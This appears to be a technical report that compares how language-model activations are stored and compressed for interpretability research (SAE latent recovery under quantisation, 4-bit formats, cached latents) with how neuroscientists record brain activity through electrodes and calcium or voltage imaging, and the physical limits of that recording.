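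Small differences in activations matter more for some uses than for others. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, tested their effect on SAEs, mainly using GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million weights. Yeung saved one layer's residual stream vectors for 20 million tokens in FP32, made altered copies of the dataset, and trained an SAE on each copy. Each SAE was trained on the same tokens in the same order, so any differences between the SAEs came from the altered numbers.

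Yeung then counted how many latents of the original SAE each new SAE had recovered. A latent counted as recovered if the new SAE had one whose activity on fresh text correlated with the original's at more than 0.9. Yeung excluded dead latents and those active on 0.1 percent of tokens or fewer, which were too rare to compare reliably, leaving about 40 percent of the total.

Two controls provide a baseline for interpreting the counts. Retraining the SAE on identical data with the same random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, reproduced it exactly and recovered 100 percent of the latents. Changing only the seed reduced recovery to 23.0 percent.

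Yeung then changed about one in a million of the dataset's 15 billion numbers by the smallest step that FP32 allows, and recovery fell to 70.5 percent. Such tiny changes have a large effect because the difference grows during training. When Yeung altered only the first batch, by about one part in ten million, recovery fell to 64.7 percent. The same change halfway through training left recovery at 99.9 percent.

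In the test closest to an imperfect replay, Yeung ran GPT-2 itself in BF16 instead of FP32, which changed the activations by about 1 percent overall. SAEs trained on the new activations recovered 50 to 51 percent of the original SAE's latents, although they reconstructed vectors just as well. When Yeung instead applied the original SAE to the new activations, its latents' values had an average correlation of 0.998 with their values on the old activations.

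Researchers who apply existing SAEs to recomputed activations can therefore mostly ignore rounding differences. Those who train a new SAE on recomputed activations should expect some different latents, though the change should be smaller than a new seed would cause. If nothing in the setup has changed, the recomputed activations are identical to the originals, as Yeung confirmed by rerunning part of the text later.

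### Fewer bits per value

Lossless compression, which preserves every bit, saves little. Yeung compressed 16-bit activations with zstd, a common compression program, and saved only 8 percent. Goodfire saved about 23 percent on activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, perhaps because BF16 uses more of its bits to store a number's rough size, which varies less than the number's exact digits.

Larger savings require rounding. With 4 bits, each value can take at most 16 levels, and the simplest method spaces them according to the largest number in each vector. This works badly because a few positions in the vector, called outlier channels, have much larger values than the rest. If one number is 700 and the others are around 10, the levels are 100 apart and every number except the largest rounds to zero.

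Yeung fixed this by standardising each channel first. The program subtracts the channel's average over a sample of the data and divides by its standard deviation, so that all channels have a similar range. This adds only two numbers per channel for the entire dataset, so the file stays about the same size. Some versions also mix the channels with a fixed random rotation.

The table shows results for GPT-2 small. "Stable latents" are the 774 that also appeared when Yeung trained on the original data with two other seeds. The error is the share of the variation in the vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

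| Training data | Bytes per token | Latents recovered | Stable latents recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1,536 | 60.6% | 95.7% | 0.1355 |
| 8-bit, standardised and rotated | 772 | 53.8% | 94.2% | 0.1356 |
| 4-bit, standardised and rotated | 388 | 37.7% | 88.8% | 0.1359 |
| 4-bit, simplest method | 388 | 15.6% | 58.9% | 0.1968 |
| 256 main directions only (PCA) | 512 | 7.8% | 34.8% | 0.3640 |
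| Original data, new seed | 3,072 | 23.0% | not applicable | 0.1355 |

Standardised 4-bit data did equally well without the rotation, at 38.0 percent. Both versions changed the SAE less than a new seed did, while the simplest 4-bit method changed it more. Recovery was 60.6 percent with 16-bit data, but most of that loss probably comes from the instability of training, since changing one number in a million already reduced recovery to 70.5 percent.

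Reconstruction error revealed the damage from the simplest 4-bit method and from PCA, but not the differences between the better formats. Between 16-bit and standardised 4-bit data, the error rose by only 0.0004, while the share of recovered latents fell by more than a third. As the last row shows, an SAE trained with a new seed reconstructs the vectors equally well with a mostly different set of latents, so the error cannot show which set an SAE has found.

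Other tools gave mostly similar results. Linear probes trained on standardised and rotated 4-bit data were as accurate as those trained on the original, while probes trained on the simplest 4-bit data were 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate. PCA barely reduced the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative, but the probe learned a very different direction, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how the model represents sentiment.

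Yeung also tested whether using the saved space for more data helped. The 4-bit format fit 79 million tokens in the space that 20 million take at 16 bits. SAEs trained on the two datasets agreed equally well with SAEs trained on uncompressed data, so the extra tokens made no measurable difference. Smaller files also sped up training only slightly, with the best 4-bit setup running 1.09 times as fast as the best 32-bit one on an A100.

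### What 4 bits would do for Kimi K2 Thinking

Storing activations in 4 bits would save a factor of four on Kimi K2 Thinking. A comparison with FP32 would give a factor of eight, but BF16 is already an exact copy for a model that runs in BF16. At 4 bits, one layer of the research corpus would take 10.8 TB and all 61 layers 660 TB. A group could store one layer in the cloud for 13 months, or all 61 for almost a week, before storage cost as much as one more run. A month of Google's traffic would still take 0.7 ZB.

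Nobody knows whether standardised 4-bit data would work as well on a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking. Yeung's other test model, Pythia-1.4B, is about 700 times smaller. The simplest 4-bit method did even worse on it than on GPT-2, recovering 2.8 percent of the latents at layer 8 and 0.8 percent at layer 16, compared with 15.7 and 18.4 percent for a new seed. Standardising and rotating the data raised recovery to about 26 percent at both layers. These results suggest that outlier channels cause more trouble in larger models. If so, careless compression of a frontier model's activations could be very damaging.

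The training runs were also short. Most used 33 million tokens, counting repeats, and the longest used 328 million, while Gemma Scope's SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion. With longer training, SAEs from different seeds shared more latents. At ten times the usual length, a new seed recovered 42.3 percent of the latents, compared with 46.3 percent for 4-bit data with standardisation and rotation and 50.6 percent for 16-bit data. The simplest 4-bit method stayed at about 16 percent despite the longer training. The detailed ranking applies only to TopK SAEs on the residual stream. With SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent, as Gemma Scope's do, all the better formats scored within a few points of a new seed.

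Yeung recommends measuring the effect of a new seed separately for each model and layer, which takes four training runs. This was easy on GPT-2, where almost all the training ran on one laptop. For an SAE with a million latents on Kimi K2 Thinking, four dense runs would take about 600 GPU-hours, or $3,600. Cutting storage from 33 TB to 10.8 TB saves about $440 a month in the cloud, so the savings would take about eight months to cover the cost of the check on one layer.

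Cruder methods can also compress existing caches. Draye and colleagues reduced the cache for Llama 3.2 1B from about 20 TB to around 4 TB by storing activations in 8 bits and then compressing them with zstd. They report a saving of up to 3.6 times, but these figures imply a factor of about five. They also report a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent from the 8-bit step. Yeung's 4-bit format, which uses standardisation and rotation, had a lower error of about 10 percent on GPT-2.

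The two errors come from different models and perhaps different formulas. But CLT-Forge uses one scale for each layer, so a single outlier can make the levels coarser for many tokens. Standardising each channel would probably help. Draye and colleagues do not test how the compression affects the latents a transcoder learns.

### Keeping only the active latents

Once a group has an SAE, it can save the latents instead of the vectors. Only a few latents are active for each token, so the group needs to store only their indices and values. With 64 active latents out of a million, and 5 bytes for each (3 for the index and 2 for the value), one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take 320 bytes per token instead of 14,336. Storing the latents from all 61 layers for the research corpus would take about 59 TB, less than twice the space of one layer's full vectors.

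Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, did this for Gemma 2 2B with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. The active latents for 24 million tokens took about 12 GB per layer, or 500 bytes per token per layer. A 16-bit copy of the residual stream would take about nine times as much. Computing and saving the latents for all layers took roughly 5 hours on one A100.

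Finding the active latents in all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking, a frontier model, means running encoders that take 14 times as much computation as the model's own forward pass. The encoders use GPUs more efficiently than the model does, so running them on the research corpus might take about 1,500 GPU-hours, or $9,000. Encoding one layer would cost only about $150.

The record also loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was about 14 percent of the variation in Yeung's GPT-2 experiments. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 suggests that the lost part can matter a great deal to the model's performance. The saved latents also depend on one particular SAE. If a better one appears, the group cannot compute the new latents from the old ones and has to run the model again.

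Saved latents are more useful as an index. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used them to find 100 text samples for each latent they wanted to study, then reran the model on those samples to trace which earlier tokens and components had activated that latent. This took about 8 GPU-hours for 1,000 latents. They could recover the activations they needed from the text, so they never had to store the full vectors.

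## How much can neuroscience record from a living brain?

Neuroscientists can't rerun a brain to recover activity that their instruments missed during an experiment, whereas researchers who have deleted a model's activations can compute them again from the text. The instruments also have to work in or through living tissue, which limits recordings far more than the price of disks does.

Biological neurons signal to other cells mainly through spikes, which are electrical pulses that last one or two milliseconds. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), which analyzes the physical limits of neural recording, describes some neurons that spike less than once in ten seconds and others that spike 500 times a second. Researchers commonly assume an average of five spikes per second. The mouse brain has about 75 million neurons, and the human brain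 has about 80 billion.

Electrodes detect single spikes but record from relatively few neurons. Microscopes can record up to a million neurons, but usually too slowly to detect single spikes.

### Electrodes on a needle

The Neuropixels probe is a widely used electrode device. Its shank, the part that goes into the brain, is a strip of silicon 10 mm long, 70 micrometres (µm) wide and 24 µm thick, according to UC San Diego's *Wired to Think*. When a neuron close to the shank spikes, the voltage at the nearest electrodes changes by 0.1 to 1 millivolt, and electronics on the probe turn the voltages into numbers.

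*Neuropixels Probes*, an online guide to the devices, lists 960 electrodes on the original version, Neuropixels 1.0. They share 384 recording channels, so researchers choose in software which 384 electrodes to use. Each channel takes 30,000 samples a second, enough to capture the shape of a spike as well as its timing. At 2 bytes per sample, the probe produces

384 × 30,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 23 MB per second

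or 83 GB per hour. A separate stream, with 2,500 samples a second per channel, captures slow signals that many neurons produce together. It adds about 7 GB per hour.

The number of channels differs from the number of neurons recorded. A single neuron often appears on more than a dozen electrodes, according to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*, and one electrode picks up several neurons. By August 2025, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in the United States, had processed recordings from 3,126 probes. These recordings contained over a million probable neurons, or about 320 per probe, of which about 220 passed stricter quality checks.

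Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues introduced a smaller probe in *Neuropixels 2.0* (2021). It still has 384 channels, but one version has 5,120 electrodes spread over four parallel shanks. Two of these probes and their shared circuit board weigh about 1.1 grams, light enough for a mouse to carry while moving freely. The researchers recorded from 6,144 electrodes in one mouse by making eight successive recordings, each from 768 electrodes.

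Brains move slightly inside the skull, so a neuron can drift from one electrode to the next and seem to stop firing. Steinmetz and colleagues wrote software to correct for this and tested it by moving a probe up and down. The correction lowered the average correlation between a neuron's firing rate and the probe's position from 0.22 to 0.07, close to the 0.04 expected by chance.

They also recorded from the same neurons on different days, identifying each neuron by its responses to a set of images. This worked for more than 90 percent of neurons for up to two weeks and more than 80 percent for up to two months. Olah's remark that a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting cell is therefore less true than it used to be.

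The latest version, the Quad Base probe, has 1,536 channels, four times as many as its predecessors. Six Quad Base probes produce about 550 MB per second, or 4 TB in a two-hour experiment.

### Working out which neuron fired

Each electrode records a mixture of noise and spikes from several neurons. Spike sorting means finding the spikes and working out which ones came from the same neuron. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute does it.

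The software first removes slow voltage changes and any noise that appears on all channels at once. It also estimates how far the brain has drifted. A program called Kilosort4 then groups spikes with similar shapes on the same group of electrodes into one unit, ideally a single neuron. Further checks are used to find mistakes. For example, a neuron cannot fire again for a brief period after each spike, so a unit with many spikes in very quick succession probably mixes several neurons.

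Processing a recording can take much longer than the experiment. On one machine, a two-hour recording from six Quad Base probes would take over a week to process. Buccino and colleagues estimate that the Allen Institute's pipeline, which splits the job by probe and shank and runs the parts on many machines, would take 10 hours. That may be optimistic, since their more detailed calculation for six Neuropixels 1.0 probes, which have a quarter as many channels, gives 18.4 hours. Cloud computing for this smaller job costs about $67.

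Nobody knows the correct answer for a real recording, so it is hard to tell how well spike sorting works. Buccino and colleagues added artificial spikes from 4,800 simulated neurons to real recordings and counted how many the software found. They compared the sorted spikes with the added ones and defined accuracy as

accuracy = correct spikes / (correct + missed + false spikes)

Kilosort4 found 3,652 of the 4,800 added neurons with an accuracy of at least 20 percent, which is a low bar. An older version, Kilosort2.5, found 3,046. Even good software therefore missed about a quarter of the neurons, and the choice of program affects which neurons a researcher sees.

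Sorting greatly reduces the amount of data. If 320 neurons each spike five times a second, and each spike is stored in 8 bytes, an hour of spikes takes 46 MB, about 1,800 times less than the raw voltages. But a laboratory that keeps only the spikes can't sort the recording again with better software. The Allen Institute switched its standard sorting program to Kilosort4 nine months after it started using the pipeline.

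WavPack, an audio compression program, shrinks Neuropixels recordings by a factor of about 3.5 without losing any information. It can also discard some detail to reduce each sample from 16 bits to an average of 2.25, which shrinks files to about a seventh of their original size. An hour of recording from a Neuropixels 1.0 probe then takes about 12 GB.

Buccino and colleagues tested this lossy compression in the same way, with a new random set of artificial spikes. The compression made no significant difference to accuracy for Neuropixels 1.0 and slightly reduced it for Neuropixels 2.0, mainly for neurons with weak signals. Across both probes, the number of added neurons that Kilosort4 found fell about 6 percent, from 3,612 to 3,405. Kilosort4 still did better on the compressed recordings than Kilosort2.5 did on uncompressed ones.

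### Filming calcium

Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, often using a virus to carry the gene into the cells. They then film the neurons through a microscope. Essentially all such proteins derive from fluorescent proteins found in jellyfish and other sea animals (Abdelfattah, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022, *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*).

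Calcium imaging blurs together spikes that follow each other closely, because calcium rises within about a millisecond of a spike but takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall, and the protein also takes time to respond. Sampling is usually slow too. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 1 to 30 images a second (hertz, or Hz). At 2 Hz, a neuron that spikes five times a second fires two or three times between images.

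Most brains are opaque, so researchers commonly use a two-photon microscope. It focuses an infrared laser on one point, and the fluorescent protein glows only where two photons reach it almost simultaneously, which happens only at the focus. Researchers can therefore tell where the light came from even if it scatters on its way out. However, the laser has to scan every point in turn.

Light beads microscopy, a faster variant, can record up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex (the outer layer of the brain) at about 2 Hz, according to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of recording methods. That is about 1 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain. The review suggests that several such microscopes side by side could cover most of the cortex, though still at a low speed.

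The processed data from such a recording are small. Storing a 4-byte brightness value for each of a million neurons twice a second takes 29 GB per hour, about a third of what one Neuropixels 1.0 probe produces. The raw film is much larger. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* (Zhong, Natan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-photon microscope that recorded calcium from over 14,000 mouse neurons. The microscope can write 256 MB to disk per second, or 920 GB per hour.

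Larval zebrafish are nearly transparent, so a microscope can illuminate a whole slice of the brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80 percent of the brain. By 2013, researchers had recorded about 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, imaging the brain once every 1.25 seconds.

"Whole-brain" recordings do not always distinguish individual neurons. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) filmed zebrafish brains at 10 Hz but distinguished only about 2,000 regions per fish. Each region probably contained several neurons, though they call each one a "neuron" for simplicity.

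### Filming voltage

Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness depends on the neuron's voltage, so it can show single spikes. It also shows smaller voltage changes that do not lead to a spike, which Neuropixels probes cannot measure for individual neurons. Researchers traditionally measure these changes by attaching a fine glass tube to the cell, and they have done this with at most four neurons at once in a living animal.

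Zhong and colleagues recorded voltage from 182 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, taking one image every 1.25 milliseconds. The small voltage changes were strongly synchronised across the neurons, but the spikes were much less so. In another recording, they doubled the imaged area and captured 225 neurons, but each image took 2.6 milliseconds.

The microscope can scan about 100 million pixels per second, so taking images faster leaves fewer pixels for each one. Both recordings used around 80 million pixels per second. Five images a second would be enough for calcium, and at that rate the microscope could cover 160 times as many pixels per image as in the faster voltage recording.

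Zanichelli and colleagues report that voltage imaging in larval zebrafish is approaching tens of thousands of neurons at speeds high enough to capture spikes, though only for short periods.

### Heat, scattered light and too few photons

Marblestone and colleagues asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. The volume of data would not be the main problem. Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond, to show whether the neuron spiked, would produce 75 billion bits (9.4 GB) per second. One network adapter in an AI server can carry more than five times that much.

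Compression would reduce it further, because spikes are rare. If a neuron spikes in a given millisecond with probability p, and f is the number of samples per second, the information in its spikes is

H = −f × [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits per second. For five spikes a second, p is 0.005 and H is about 45 bits per second instead of 1,000. The whole mouse brain would then produce about 0.4 GB per second. A real instrument would need more than this minimum, since it also has to tell spikes from noise.

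Heat is a much harder limit. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a constant 40 milliwatts would warm a mouse brain by 2°C, about as much as it can tolerate for hours. Two-photon imaging needs at least one laser pulse per neuron per image. With pulses of 0.1 nanojoules, and the number of neurons rounded up to 100 million, the laser would deliver

10⁸ neurons × 1,000 images per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

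which is 250 times the limit. Brighter artificial dyes might bring this down to around 100 milliwatts, still more than twice the limit.

The 40-milliwatt figure is a rough and probably cautious estimate for a steady state. Zhong and colleagues used 163 milliwatts of laser power for their 182 neurons, but their trials lasted about eight seconds, and a mouse brain takes two or three minutes to warm up fully. They also imaged neurons close to the surface, where the brain can lose heat more easily.

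Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep a microscope can image. Visible light gives usable images only down to a few hundred micrometres, and infrared light to one or two millimetres. The mouse cortex is about 1.2 mm thick, so two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light, can reach much of it but not most of the brain underneath. In the interview *Navigating neurophotonics, words of wisdom*, the physicist David Kleinfeld says that at a depth of perhaps 2 mm "the light becomes a cloud". Researchers can see deeper by inserting small lenses or optical fibres into the brain, but these displace tissue, as electrodes do.

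An image taken in a hundredth of the time also collects a hundredth of the photons, unless the researchers use more light. Fewer photons make a spike harder to see because photons arrive at random. If a neuron sends an average of 100 photons to the detector per image, the count typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100. A spike changes the brightness of Zhong and colleagues' protein by about 20 percent, or 20 photons, which is only twice the random variation. With 400 photons, a spike would change the count by 80, four times the random variation of 20, and would be much easier to see.

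More light heats the tissue and bleaches the protein, permanently dimming it. In Zhong and colleagues' recording, the protein lost about 15 percent of its brightness in less than four minutes. Researchers therefore have to trade off the number of neurons, the sampling speed and the length of the experiment.

### Could electrodes reach every neuron?

Electrodes avoid the problem of scattered light, but each one detects only nearby neurons. The signal shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 28 µm or so of distance. If a neuron right next to the electrode is 100 times as strong as the noise, the electrode can detect neurons up to

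28 µm × ln(100) ≈ 130 µm

away. Making the electrode ten times less noisy would extend this only to about 190 µm.

About 800 neurons lie within 130 µm of an electrode in the mouse cortex, too many to separate. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that one electrode can carry at most 40,000 bits per second about the more distant 400. Reporting those neurons' spikes to the millisecond takes 400,000 bits per second, or 20,000 with ideal compression. Assigning every spike to the right neuron is therefore barely possible in theory, and real software does far worse. The number of electrodes needed depends mostly on how many neurons the software can separate.

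| Neurons per electrode | Electrodes for a mouse brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 | About 130,000 | Perfect spike sorting, with some overlap between electrodes |
| 100 | 750,000 | Rough theoretical limit |
| 10 | 7.5 million | Optimistic estimate for software in 2013 |
| 3 | 25 million | Typical upper end in recent experiments |

Six Quad Base probes have 9,216 channels. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take about 800 times as many channels if each electrode picked up ten neurons, and about 2,700 times as many if each picked up three.

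These electrodes also take up space. As a first guess, Marblestone and colleagues allowed the electrodes to displace 1 percent of the brain. With 7.5 million electrodes, each on its own 4 mm wire, the wires could be at most about 0.4 µm thick. Factories can make structures that small, so the researchers thought volume alone was unlikely to rule out recording the whole mouse brain.

Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* (2019). They estimated signal strength, heat, available space and the strength of materials, and concluded that rigid electrodes could record essentially every neuron in the cortex. They proposed very thin diamond needles covered with layers of wiring, insulation and electrodes. They thought the brainstem and spinal cord of a moving animal would require better flexible electrodes.

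*Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, because electrodes damage tissue as they go in. The paper also allows 1 percent displacement, but assumes three neurons per electrode, in line with recent experiments. A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 92,000 neurons, would then need 30,667 electrodes on 608 shanks, each at most 4.6 µm thick. A Neuropixels shank's cross-section is about 100 times too large for this. With 100 neurons per electrode, 59 shanks of up to 14.7 µm would be enough, but the Neuropixels cross-section would still be about ten times too large.

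Kaszás and colleagues also estimated how many neurons each device destroys for every neuron it records, a ratio they call the butcher number. A Neuropixels probe that recorded 200 neurons destroyed about 927, a ratio of 4.6. For the electrode arrays that doctors implant in patients, the ratio was 190 to 290. The lowest ratio was 1.5, from a thin flexible probe that recorded only 20 neurons. A flexible device that recorded 1,355 neurons had a ratio of 2.3. Recording nearly every neuron would require a ratio below 0.05.

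These ratios are rough estimates based mainly on device size, and they include only damage from insertion. Over time, rigid probes can also cause scarring and kill most neurons up to 100 µm away. If shanks were placed close enough together to detect every neuron, these damaged zones would overlap.

Much therefore depends on whether extremely thin needles can be pushed into a brain. The force a needle can withstand before bending is proportional to its material's stiffness and to the fourth power of its thickness. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a tungsten needle 10 µm thick and 2 mm long could barely withstand a typical insertion force. At 4.6 µm thick, it would withstand only about 1/22 as much force. Diamond is two to three times as stiff as tungsten, which makes up only a small part of the difference, though a thinner needle also needs less force to insert. Kleinfeld and colleagues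 may be right that such needles are physically possible, but none of the devices that Kaszás and colleagues reviewed comes close.

Progress with electrodes has also been slow. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) cites a 2011 estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 5,000 neurons to all 75 million in a mouse brain would take about a century.

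### How much of each brain have researchers recorded?

Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an organism's neurons at once while telling the individual neurons apart. The table shows roughly how close researchers have come.

| Organism | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a 1 mm roundworm) | 300 | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | Around 100,000 | About 80% |
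| Mouse | 75 million | About 1% |
| Human | 80 billion | Hundreds of neurons, or less than 0.000002% |

The worm has by far the fewest neurons, but researchers record a smaller share of them than they do in the zebrafish. Only about half are in the head, where researchers usually point the microscope, and the rest are spread along a body that constantly bends. In one large study, researchers filmed about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, at 1.7 Hz. The 1,000 minutes of film took up about 30 GB after processing. The brightness values alone would take up only about 60 MB at 4 bytes each, so most of the 30 GB must be other data, perhaps images.

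The recordings are also short. Each worm in that study spent 16 minutes of its roughly two-week life under the microscope. In every species, the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. Most large recordings require the animal's head to stay fixed, so they show little of how its brain works during normal behaviour.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of single neurons in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They recommend collecting complete datasets from small animals instead, including experiments in which researchers activate one neuron and record how the others respond. Researchers have already done this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took different routes from the ones predicted from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside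 the direct connections between them. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm has over 300, and neither electrodes nor calcium imaging can detect them directly.

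## How do recordings of models and of brains compare?

Recordings of brains and of models are both files of numbers, so their sizes are easy to compare. The table below compares three ways of recording a mouse brain with Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 Thinking, which ran at 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU server. Goodfire saved only one layer, so the row for all 61 layers is calculated.

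| Recording | Units covered | Share of the system | Values per second | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Neuropixels 1.0 probe | About 320 neurons | 0.0004% | 11.5 million | 23 MB |
| Six Quad Base probes | Up to about 7,700 neurons | 0.01% | 276 million | 553 MB |
| Light beads microscope | 1 million neurons | About 1% | 141 million | 282 MB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 7,168 residual values | 0.08% | 100 million | 201 MB |
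| Kimi K2 Thinking, all 61 layers | 437,248 residual values | 5% | 6.1 billion | 12.2 GB |

The shares are fractions of the mouse's 75 million neurons and of the roughly 17 MB of activations the model computes per token, excluding attention scores. The neuron count for the Quad Base probes assumes that each channel picks up as many neurons as on Neuropixels 1.0. This count may be too high, since Neuropixels advertises only "hundreds of neurons" per probe. The microscope's data rate assumes 2 bytes for each of the 141 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second that Abdelfattah and colleagues give for light beads microscopy.

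One layer of the model produces about as much data as nine Neuropixels 1.0 probes, and six Quad Base probes produce nearly three times as much as that layer. But recording all the model's layers would produce 22 times as much data as the six probes. Goodfire's recording covers a smaller share of the model than the microscope covers of the mouse brain.

The model's data rate is a total across many unrelated documents, which a server processes at once to reach 14,000 tokens per second. This is more like recording many mice than a single one. If the model writes one answer at 50 tokens per second, the residual stream at all layers comes to 44 MB per second, about as much as two Neuropixels 1.0 probes.

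Bytes are also a poor guide to how much information a recording contains. Buccino and colleagues estimate that a spike spans about 50 µm and lasts about 2 milliseconds. At 30,000 samples per second, that is 60 samples on each electrode. A spike that appears on a dozen electrodes therefore takes up 1,440 bytes at two bytes per sample, but after spike sorting the researcher needs only about 8 bytes to store which neuron fired and when.

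By Marblestone and colleagues' reasoning, the spikes of a whole mouse brain amount to 9.4 GB per second, or 0.4 GB with ideal compression. One server running Kimi K2 Thinking would produce more than 9.4 GB per second if it recorded all the model's layers, and more than 0.4 GB if it recorded three. An AI company could easily store the activity of a whole mouse brain, but no one can measure it.

### Neurons times samples

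Zanichelli and colleagues compare brain recordings by a measure that ignores the extra samples. They call it the information rate:

information rate = neurons recorded at once × samples per second (at most 200)

Electrodes take 30,000 samples a second, but researchers don't learn 150 times as much about a neuron's activity from them as they would from 200 samples. The cap of 200 samples a second is a compromise between fast electrodes and slow calcium imaging, and it loses some detail for the few neurons that can spike 500 times a second.

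| Recording | Neurons | Samples counted per second | Information rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage imaging, mouse | 182 | 200 | 36,000 |
| One Neuropixels 1.0 probe, mouse | 320 | 200 | 64,000 |
| Calcium imaging, larval zebrafish (2013) | 100,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| Six Quad Base probes, mouse | 7,700 | 200 | 1.5 million |
| Calcium imaging, mouse | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Theoretical maximum, mouse | 75 million | 200 | 15 billion |

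By this measure, six Quad Base probes score almost as high as a microscope that records 130 times as many neurons. The microscope records about 1 percent of the neurons at 1 percent of the capped speed, so it scores just over a ten-thousandth of the theoretical maximum.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best information rates in brain recording have risen about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, recordings would reach the maximum for a mouse in about 33 years, compared with about a century if progress followed the growth in the number of neurons that electrodes record. But heat and scattered light may stop the rise in information rates long before recordings reach that maximum.

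Despite its name, the measure counts samples, not information. It gives a blurry calcium value the same weight as a clean voltage reading, and it doesn't account for the length of the recording, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out.

Kimi K2 Thinking's 6.1 billion residual values per second are about 40 percent of the maximum for a mouse brain. A single conversation at 50 tokens per second produces 22 million residual values per second, which is 0.15 percent of the mouse maximum and about 11 times the rate of the million-neuron recording. One residual value is not equivalent to one neuron, which limits the significance of these comparisons.

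### Why a residual value is not a neuron

A neuron is the same cell however a researcher describes the brain, but the numbers in a residual stream vector depend on the choice of axes. For example, the vector (3, 4) can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. If someone turns the axes so that the first one points along the arrow, the numbers become (5, 0), although the arrow hasn't moved.

A developer could turn the axes of Kimi K2 Thinking's whole residual stream like this by merging a few scaling factors into the weight matrices and adjusting every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. All 7,168 numbers would change, but the model would give the same answers, apart from rounding. However, training leaves some traces in the axes, such as the outlier channels that make compression difficult.

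Directions are therefore more natural units than single coordinates. McDougall and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which adding together a few directions from a large set closely approximates many of a model's activations. But directions are hard to count, because their number depends on the size of the SAE. An SAE with a million latents has 146 times as many directions as Kimi K2 Thinking's residual stream has coordinates. A total over several layers also counts some directions more than once, because SAEs for different layers often contain near-duplicates.

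The neurons in the feed-forward blocks are a better comparison, since each has its own input weights and non-linear response. Kimi K2 Thinking has about 47 million of them, while a mouse brain has 75 million neurons. The model computes about 1.1 million of its neurons for each token.

Artificial neurons are much simpler than biological ones. An artificial neuron outputs one number per token, which depends only on that token's input. A biological neuron changes continuously, and its response depends on its recent past. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kB of memory, presumably mostly for connections, and 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. Those figures are for simplified neurons with at most five compartments.

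### The archives

The NIH BRAIN Initiative, a US government programme that has funded new tools for neuroscience for more than a decade, has one of the largest collections of brain data. By August 2025, its nine data repositories held nearly 12 PB, and some single datasets were larger than 300 TB (*NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap*, 2025).

McDougall and colleagues stored 110 PB for Gemma Scope 2 alone, about nine times as much as the BRAIN repositories hold. The difference in recorded activity is probably larger, because the repositories also hold other data, such as anatomical images and gene sequences. Ten of Goodfire's servers would produce 12 PB in about 27 hours if they saved the residual stream at all 61 layers.

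A small archive of brain recordings can be worth more than a large archive of activations, because laboratories cannot regenerate the recordings.

The structure of a brain, however, takes far more space to store than that of a model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images detailed enough to trace the wiring of a whole mouse brain would take about an exabyte, and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 ZB. The best compression methods might shrink the mouse images by up to 128 times, to about 8 PB. Kimi K2 Thinking's weights, which completely describe its connections, fit easily on one hard drive.

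Researchers can take years to map a dead brain because they don't have to keep the tissue alive. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain is more realistic than a complete recording of its activity. They hope to learn from small animals how to predict activity from structure. Anyone with a language model's weights can already calculate its activity exactly.

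### Noise and missing values

Neuropixels 2.0 stores each voltage as a 12-bit number, according to Neuropixels. This divides its 10-millivolt range into 4,096 steps of about 2.4 microvolts each. The probe's own noise is typically 6.8 microvolts, nearly three steps, so the last bit or two of each sample is mostly noise. This helps explain why Buccino and colleagues could discard so much detail and still find most of the neurons. By contrast, a model that runs in BF16 uses all 16 bits of each activation in its computation.

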